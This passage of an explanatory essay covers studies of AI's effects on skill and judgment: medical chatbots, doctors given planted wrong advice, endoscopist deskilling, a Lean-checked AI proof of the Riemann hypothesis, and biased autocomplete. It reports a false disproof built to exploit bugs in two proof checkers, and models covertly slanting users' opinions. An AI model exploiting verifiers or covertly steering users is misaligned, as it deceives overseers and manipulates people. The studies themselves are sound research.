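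Cash and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from never acquiring it. Most of the experiments here concern acquisition, though some evidence points to loss among experts, including endoscopists who had begun using AI to find growths. Cash and colleagues doubt that such effects extend to basic abilities such as working memory and attention. Training these abilities has mostly improved performance only on the trained task, so failing to exercise them may not do much harm either. But schooling does seem to improve them modestly, so Cash and colleagues leave open what would happen to a child who relied on AI for much of their thinking from an early age.

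*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure learning only on a smaller scale than people use AI, and that AI companies' large sets of usage data don't record learning. A company can count how many students ask its chatbot for help with algebra, but it can't tell from its logs which of them could solve the next equation alone.

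## Patients and doctors who misread or over-trust medical answers

A chatbot's medical answer can be sound and still not help the person reading it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three language models written accounts of patients' symptoms, and the models nearly always named a condition that fitted. Members of the public who used the same models named one in about a third of cases at best, and people without a chatbot did better.

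The experiment, run from the University of Oxford, involved 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from hay fever to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Bean and colleagues asked participants to read a scenario as if they were the patient, choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers in the late summer and autumn of 2024. All three models are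 much weaker than the leading ones of December 2026.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | at most about 48% | about the same |

The 48% is calculated from the odds ratio that Bean and colleagues report. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If the chatbot users succeeded in 34.5% of cases, their odds were 0.345/0.655, or 0.527. Multiplying that by 1.76 gives odds of 0.927 for the control group, which corresponds to a success rate of 48%.

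The chatbots therefore made people worse at working out what might be wrong. They made no clear difference to people's choice of care, which was right about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The gap between the models and their users is much wider for naming conditions than for choosing a level of care, partly because an answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists five has more chances to include a correct one. On the level of care, where everyone had to choose a single option, the models were right 56.3% of the time on average, so even someone who followed them perfectly would often have gone to the wrong place.

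### Where the right answers got lost

In the conversation logs, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they read the whole scenario. Fewer than 34.5% of people's final answers included one. The rate was therefore about 26 percentage points lower in conversations than when the models read the scenario, and at least 34 points lower again in people's final answers.

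The early loss came largely from missing details. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed, and in nine of those 16 the user never added any symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three can point to gallstones. The scenario included these facts along with the patient's habits and medical history, and the participant had to decide which of them a doctor would want to know.

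Two people given the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One of them added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue to a bleed, so the omission mattered. But the remaining symptoms are also classic signs of meningitis, so GPT-4o should have treated them as urgent anyway.

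The models made other mistakes that had little to do with missing details. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In another, a user noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone and guided it back to the right answer.

The later loss happened when people had to choose their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been almost as accurate.

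A reader with a good textbase can repeat such a list, but to choose from it they need a situation model that includes what would distinguish one possibility from another. Someone who knows that a migraine usually builds up and a bleed strikes within seconds can compare both with their own headache. Without that knowledge, a reader has only the names "migraine" and "subarachnoid haemorrhage", and may think the more familiar one is more likely.

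Most of this was people using too little of what the model had given them, rather than over-relying on it. In about half or more of the conversations where a relevant condition came up, the person left it out of their final answer. Bean and colleagues can't tell from the logs whether these people misread, disbelieved or forgot the suggestion. There was probably some over-reliance too, since many of the wrong conditions in people's answers must have come from the models. One participant justified a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

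Human ignorance, too, is only part of the explanation. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient and told it to use everyday language and keep its messages short. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants but far less often than the models that read the full scenario. Some information seems to get lost whenever one party describes a case to another in short messages.

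The participants were also acting out scenarios. A person with real gallstones knows where it hurts and might describe the pain better, but might also be frightened or in too much pain to type much.

### Chatbots that interview the patient

Doctors don't expect patients to know which details matter, so they ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors wrote down a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient. This initial diagnosis matched the one they finally accepted in 66 of 80 new patients.

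*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots, which they could tell about their own symptoms. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash, instructed only to stick to health. The other four were instructed to gather more information before settling on a diagnosis, either by asking the standard questions that medical students learn or by choosing their own. The researchers counted a chatbot as accurate if its five suggested diagnoses included the one that the participant later reported getting from a clinician.

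The four chatbots that interviewed people were 27.6% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. Standard questions and improvised ones worked about equally well (77.5% and 72.1% accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance). The improvement came from the instructions, which suggests that much of the early loss in the Oxford experiment was avoidable even with the models of the time.

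But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not how users interpreted it. The Oxford participants had trouble choosing between two possible diagnoses, and a person who receives five has more to choose from.

Newer models don't reliably interview people unless someone tells them to. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on cases that revealed the patient's information in stages. The models often recommended non-urgent care too early, without asking for a detail they needed, and often recommended it to patients who needed urgent care.

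*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), another test without human users, gave written cases to six frontier models. The models chose an acceptable level of urgency 81.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% in the Oxford experiment, though the cases and scoring were different. When the cases were in more natural language and contained few details, the errors shifted towards underestimating the urgency, which suggests that a sparse description can still mislead a strong model. None of these three studies repeats Bean and colleagues' comparison between people with and without a chatbot.

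### Trained doctors and planted errors

Doctors know which symptoms matter and can usually tell a migraine from a bleed, so they should be better placed than patients to judge a model's suggestions. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, of the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

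Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources, and could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other doctors, who didn't know which group anyone was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

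*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The adjusted differences account for other ways the groups differed.

| Measure | Correct advice on all six cases | Wrong advice on three | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
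| Most likely diagnosis was right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases on which both groups got correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors given incorrect advice on the three altered cases scored about 28 points lower on reasoning in those cases and named the right diagnosis about 37 percentage points less often. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

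Unlike Shaw and Nave's study, the trial had no group without AI, so all of this can't be attributed to automation bias. The comparison group had a correct recommendation for every case. A doctor who spotted all three errors would still have had less help than that group, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. The data also can't show whether the doctors lacked the knowledge to diagnose the altered cases by themselves or had it and didn't use it.

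The trial also had no untrained doctors for comparison. It shows that a 20-hour course is not enough to protect people from bad advice, but the course may still have helped.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial by most of the same researchers. They gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other models had rated the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

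This result is encouraging, but the doctors may have improved by following the traffic light rather than thinking harder about the cases. Either would raise the score, but if all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green and a doctor who depended on it would have no warning. The trial also provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT-5.1 is safer than GPT-4o, because the researchers chose how often the answers were wrong.

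A test in which half the recommendations are wrong is also very unlike ordinary use, and correct advice can help a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model gave the correct diagnosis as their first choice 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. These students did far better with a model than the Oxford participants, perhaps because they knew how to describe a case and could recognise a good answer. But nobody without the model solved the polyangiitis case, so many of the students who solved it with the model were probably just trusting its answer.

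### Finding polyps after getting used to AI

The doctors in both of Qazi's trials could see the AI's advice. Researchers in Poland and several other countries studied how well doctors work on days when the AI is off.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the software was switched on only on randomly chosen days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after.

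| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6.0 points on unassisted examinations (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means doctors found adenomas in about one fewer patient in every 17. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practised for an average of nearly 28 years.

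Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to work without it. That is plausible, and in an earlier experiment they cite, doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. But their study was observational. The AI days were chosen at random, but whether an examination took place before or after the software was introduced was not, and other things changed at about the same time.

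The most important of these was workload. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme for bowel cancer, and the four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busy doctors may have looked less carefully, with or without AI. Withdrawal times would have helped check this, because doctors do most of their searching while withdrawing the scope, but the researchers had no record of them.

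The later patients also included more men, who have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues point out that this should have raised the detection rate. But the later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which should have lowered it. After adjustment for sex and age group, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. Adjusting for patient differences cannot remove the effect of a heavier workload that began at nearly the same time as the software.

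The last row of the table is also hard to explain by lost skill alone. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it was introduced, although this difference could be chance. In randomised trials, such software has raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. The doctors' own searching may have got so much worse that the software only partly made up for it, or something else, such as hurry or a different mix of patients, may have lowered detection in all examinations.

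Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. This argument is meant to rule out other trends over time, but it also makes it harder to believe that three months of part-time exposure to AI eroded the doctors' skill. A change in habits of attention, such as waiting for a box to appear on the screen, could happen more quickly and might also reverse more quickly. The study didn't follow the doctors long enough to find out.

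The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. An unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to fall by itself. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change noticeably, though doctors found so few that the study could easily have missed a difference. Later evidence may point the other way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and co-authors, calls the study's result "a reassuring signal".

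### How far a better model would help

The Oxford participants needed medical knowledge they lacked at two points, when they described their symptoms and when they chose among the suggestions. A better model can help with the description if it asks good questions, but it would help less with the choice. If it named a relevant condition in every conversation, and people included the same share of these conditions in their answers as before, they would succeed at most about half the time. That is hardly better than the highest score that people with a search engine could have achieved in 2024.

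This estimate is probably too low, because a better model would also make fewer wrong suggestions, leaving people less to sort through. But a better score on medical exams doesn't guarantee better results for users. In several of the scenarios, a model got more than 80% of exam questions on the topic right while its users scored below 20%. A chatbot could help such a patient more by naming the one dangerous possibility, explaining which symptom would point to it and asking whether they have that symptom. The patient, who has more information about their own body than the model does, could then check for it.

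For the doctors in Pakistan, a more accurate model would remove most of the problem on average. If each wrong recommendation lowers the score by 28 points and one in twenty is wrong, the average loss is 1.4 points per case, and the benefit of the other nineteen could easily exceed it. But the doctors had no way of telling which recommendations were wrong. Improving the model makes this less important for most patients, but doesn't help a patient whose recommendation is wrong. It may even make the remaining errors harder to catch, since a doctor has less reason to check each recommendation. Lack and his colleagues would have her rely on clinical trials of the tool, but she could learn from them only how often to expect an error, not when. Rules that make her responsible for overseeing the tool are based on the assumption that she can tell when it is wrong.

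The endoscopists had no output to misread on the days in question, and they knew what an adenoma looks like long before the software existed. If they did become less attentive, making the software more accurate would not restore their attention when it was off, and might give them even less reason to search for themselves when it was on. A hospital could leave the software on for every examination, but patients might then not notice any loss of attention until the software failed or their doctor moved to a hospital without it.

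## The Riemann hypothesis proof: verified by computer, not yet fully understood

Unlike the doctors in Pakistan, mathematicians have a program that can reliably tell them whether an output is wrong, provided it is a proof written in a suitable language. In November 2026 they used it on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. These other zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that if the hypothesis is true, there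 are about as many primes up to any number n as if each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, and the error is never much larger than √n. For one billion, this rule predicts about 50,849,000 primes, and there are 50,847,534. Computers can count the primes only up to a particular limit, so showing that the error stays this small for every n requires a proof.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that lets a computer check every step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a four-page note accompanied the code, but no paper. Alpöge wrote in the note that written versions ran past 250,000 pages. *Human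 Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

### How Lean checks a proof

Many programming languages give each expression a type, such as "number" or "text", and reject a program that tries to divide a word by three. Lean extends this idea to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Here is a complete proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

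```
theorem swap_parts (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. The letters p and q stand for any two propositions, ∧ means "and", and h is a given proof of "p and q". The conclusion, q ∧ p, comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof, and Lean checks it as follows:

1. Since h has the type p ∧ q, a fixed rule gives h.right the type q and h.left the type p.
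2. Another rule lets the angle brackets combine a proof of q and a proof of p into an expression of type q ∧ p.
3. This matches the conclusion, so Lean accepts the proof.

If the author had written ⟨h.left, h.right⟩, the expression would have the type p ∧ q. That doesn't match the conclusion, so Lean would reject it.

A small program called the kernel does this checking. People and AI models usually write shorter commands, which Lean expands into full expressions, but every proof has to pass the kernel, whoever wrote it.

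The kernel checks only the form of a proof. It gives the same result whether p means "it is raining" or "there are infinitely many primes", and the man in Searle's room could do the same checks by hand without knowing any mathematics. Correct form is no sign that a chatbot's prose or a legal citation is true. But the designers of Lean chose rules that derive only true statements from true statements, so any proof that follows the rules is correct.

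### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained on his blog what a Lean check does and doesn't establish. The post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), was partly a response to OpenAI, which had published 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises the four questions that Buzzard wanted people to ask:

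1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

**Matching the statements** is harder than it looks. Buzzard gives an example that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This compiles in Lean without errors. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. To notice this, a reader has to know that the theorem is about positive numbers and think to try zero. As with the medical test, only someone with a good situation model can see the mistake.

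This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. Accidentally making a statement too easy to prove would be worse. For instance, if someone defined the zeta function so that it never equalled zero, the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true, and a proof of it would compile.

Some statements depend on so many definitions that few people could check them. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean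 code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

The Riemann hypothesis was in a much better position, because its formal statement existed before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding this statement to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The statement is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Someone who knows the subject can explain each condition. For example, the zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there and the statement excludes that point. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory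 had carefully vetted the statement.

**Compiling the code** takes a powerful computer but no mathematical knowledge. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at another of its projects, a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled on servers at the University of Waterloo.

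**To confirm that the code proved the right statement**, the communities wrote a separate file stating the hypothesis using only Mathlib's definitions. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Rubinstein also found that the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption.

**Kernel bugs** had become a serious worry in 2026. A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, had passed Lean's kernel because of a missing check. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, it also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker with an unrelated bug. The disproof was designed to exploit both bugs, with the part that Lean's kernel skipped written in a form that the old nanoda would accept. A second checker therefore offers less protection than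 it seems to if a person or model can search for a false proof that gets past both.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one response, Breitner's checker con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The communities checked Alpöge's proof with con-leche, con-ron (a similar checker), Lean's own kernel and several other checkers. All accepted it, and on November 21 the communities declared "full confidence" that it was correct.

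Only the question about the statement required anyone to understand what the mathematics meant. An AI model could also compare the formal and informal statements, but a person who relied on its verdict without reading them would again be trusting an unchecked answer. Even con-leche doesn't remove the need for such reading, because someone has to read the theorem about con-leche and judge whether it guarantees what users want.

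### What mathematicians still can't explain

In their announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to work that will explain the new ideas in the proof. Alpöge's note outlines the argument, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the outline doesn't make sense to experts in the field. One of them wrote that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

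In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three results announced on the same day by how well people had "digested" them. A human-readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids came first. A proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations came second, because it has a clear strategy but needs a properly written paper. The Riemann proof came last. On a very early look, it seemed to him to use the full power of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a vast network of connections between number theory and other fields. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years.

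People have already made some progress. By November 22, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, which puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two other estimates that it derives from published theorems. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Someone who mastered it would understand the last part of the argument but would have to rely on Lean for the rest.

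On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed the same kinds of checks. This fits Alpöge's guess that most of his version was unnecessary. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read the original and 26 days to read the short one. Reading a proof is still very different from understanding it. Sernau's group also released a "readable" edition about four times as long as the compact one, presumably because the shortest proof isn't the easiest to follow.

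Until people understand the proof, they can't say with much confidence how original it is. The Lean communities mention its "new ideas". Zador, who used software to map the fields the proof draws on, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador isn't a mathematician and warns that the map was generated automatically. Both descriptions could be right, since a proof can combine known methods in an original way, but people would have to understand this proof to judge whether it does.

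Experts have also begun to explain the proof to one another. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### AI proofs that people have worked through

Other recent AI proofs have been easier to understand. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an OpenAI proof of a weaker result, that the zeros in question lie within 3/8 of the line Riemann predicted. Human experts had already made sense of that proof.

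Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. In November, a startup's AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

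Those two results also came with Lean proofs, so a machine-checked proof isn't necessarily hard to understand. The Riemann proof is probably harder mainly because it is so long and draws on so many fields.

Simplifying a proof usually takes some understanding, because one has to see which parts are essential. So the simpler proofs of the Exponential Time result are a good sign that people had understood it. The short version of the Riemann proof is weaker evidence of human understanding, since Claude helped to write it.

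A readable paper can also mislead readers about what has been verified. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's own Navier–Stokes result did not match the written proof. A mathematician might understand the paper's argument very well, but Lean had checked a different one. This resembles the chains of thought that seem plausible but don't describe what the model did. Rubinstein's guide reduces this danger by marking which parts it takes from the Lean code.

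### Whether accepting the theorem is over-reliance

Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of the Lean proof is not over-relying on AI. The proof is correct. The mathematicians ran it through checkers that don't use an AI model and would have rejected it if any step the theorem needed had been wrong, so the belief doesn't depend on how often Claude makes mistakes. Schwartz, by contrast, asked ChatGPT to confirm a case that ChatGPT had invented.

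The usual alternative, having an expert read the proof, is less reliable. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, Vakil noted that readers had sent him problems in the proof that they had found with the help of AI models. Three of OpenAI's October papers, all without Lean code, had to be retracted by mid-November because of a sign error. Aaronson wrote on November 20 that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction.

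Long before AI, mathematicians also relied on proofs they hadn't read. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 journal pages, and many people who use the theorem have read very few of them.

A verified theorem can be useful to people who know nothing about its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller published a method for testing whether a number is prime. With a later refinement by Eric Bach, the test is certain to give the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true and one tries every base up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 for a 100-digit n. Other tests already offered certainty, but now this one does too, and a programmer can rely on it without understanding any of the proof's 17 million lines.

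Readers can still rely too much on the words "checked in Lean". Someone who took this phrase to mean that Lean had verified the main theorem would be wrong about those 38 or so OpenAI papers. Similarly, the successful check of Alpöge's code gives no support to the explanation in his note, which might describe the code poorly.

### What the checkers can't supply

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that this kind of acceptance misses what a proof is for. They think proofs are special because they give people reasons that don't rest on anyone's word, since a reader can in principle go through a proof alone and see that it works. They acknowledge that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, but think people can still share and build on the ideas in them.

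This objection is only partly convincing about trust. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks instead of taking Alpöge's word, although they then have to trust the software and the machine. De Toffoli and Duede's point about understanding is stronger, because a successful check is an excellent reason to believe that the hypothesis is true but doesn't show why it is true.

The difference matters in practice because mathematicians would like to know whether the same pattern holds for the zeros of many other L-functions. Someone who understood Alpöge's proof could say which steps depend on special features of the Dirichlet functions and which might work more widely. Hills counts the ability to draw the right conclusion in a similar case as one sign of understanding, and a certificate doesn't provide that ability. If mathematicians asked Claude to prove the next case and it succeeded,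 they would have another theorem but still wouldn't know what the cases had in common.

In September, before any of these results appeared, Tao (2026) raised a related worry that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer would hardly change weather forecasting, since engineers and scientists already know how well their fluid simulations work. The problem was valuable largely because people might develop new methods while trying to solve it, and they have less reason to try once the answer is known.

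One remedy is to give mathematicians more credit for explaining proofs. In *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, Sanderson (2026) points out that mathematicians have long treated new proofs as a sign of progress in human understanding, which works badly when a model can produce a proof without improving that understanding. He proposes that universities and journals reward "motivated explanations", which show why someone would think of each step, much as they have rewarded solutions to open problems.

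David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally takes responsibility for the work and can answer further questions about it. Tao was glad that the Riemann proof at least had a human author whom people could ask. But Alpöge has said he couldn't have produced anything readable. Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

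An earlier project shows that checking a proof in Lean can also help people understand it. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist at the University of Bonn, challenged Lean users to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. It concerned "liquid" vector spaces, part of their attempt to rebuild the foundations of analysis. Scholze had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof. He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details, and he still had small doubts about it.

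A team led by Johan Commelin verified the hardest part within six months and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. The proof was right, and Commelin found a way to avoid one of its more difficult ingredients. Scholze, who answered the team's questions, said he finally saw why the argument worked. It turned a problem about real numbers into a better-behaved problem about whole numbers, which he hadn't realised when he wrote the proof.

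Buzzard had a five-year grant to lead people in translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and Anthropic did the job in eleven days with dozens of Claude agents. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said the result tells us nothing about mathematics. Experts already understood a proof of Fermat's theorem, so there was less to learn from formalising it. But Commelin's team also had to work out each step before they could write it in Lean, just as the Turkish students with the tutor had to solve their own problems. Anyone who wants to learn as much from the Riemann proof will have to do similar work on Sernau's 300,000 readable lines, even though the checkers have already accepted the theorem.

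## A biased writing assistant, and what epistemic autonomy requires

People have to weigh for themselves the arguments about whether a country should abolish the death penalty, because no proof checker can settle the question. A tool that finishes their sentences can influence how they weigh those arguments. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and five colleagues published two experiments on this influence in *Science Advances*. Across the two experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays on disputed issues, many of them with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

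*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and in favour of testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion of standardised testing on a five-point scale, along with their opinions on unrelated topics, which were included to hide the study's purpose.

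People with the slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the suggestions favored than people who wrote unaided. An average shift of that size could mean that half of them moved one step, or that one in eight went from a firm no to a firm yes. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people with autocomplete never accepted a suggestion, but their opinions shifted too.

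In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier. The tool, now running on GPT-4, leaned left on the death penalty and modified organisms and right on felon voting and fracking, according to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased*. When one participant typed "In my view," it added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Only the people with the tool moved from their earlier opinions towards its side.

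Few of them noticed, and most denied that the tool had influenced them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Naaman, one of the researchers, had seen the same in an earlier experiment. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), he said that co-writing feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid". In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the slant before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

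The experiments were not designed to explain why opinions moved. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, or infer their views from it. The slanted arguments may also come to mind more easily. This last explanation best fits the people who accepted no suggestions, although the suggestions may have influenced what they wrote in their own words. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows how long the shift lasts. Both models are old, but a newer one could follow an instruction to favour one side at least as well.

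### Whose opinion results

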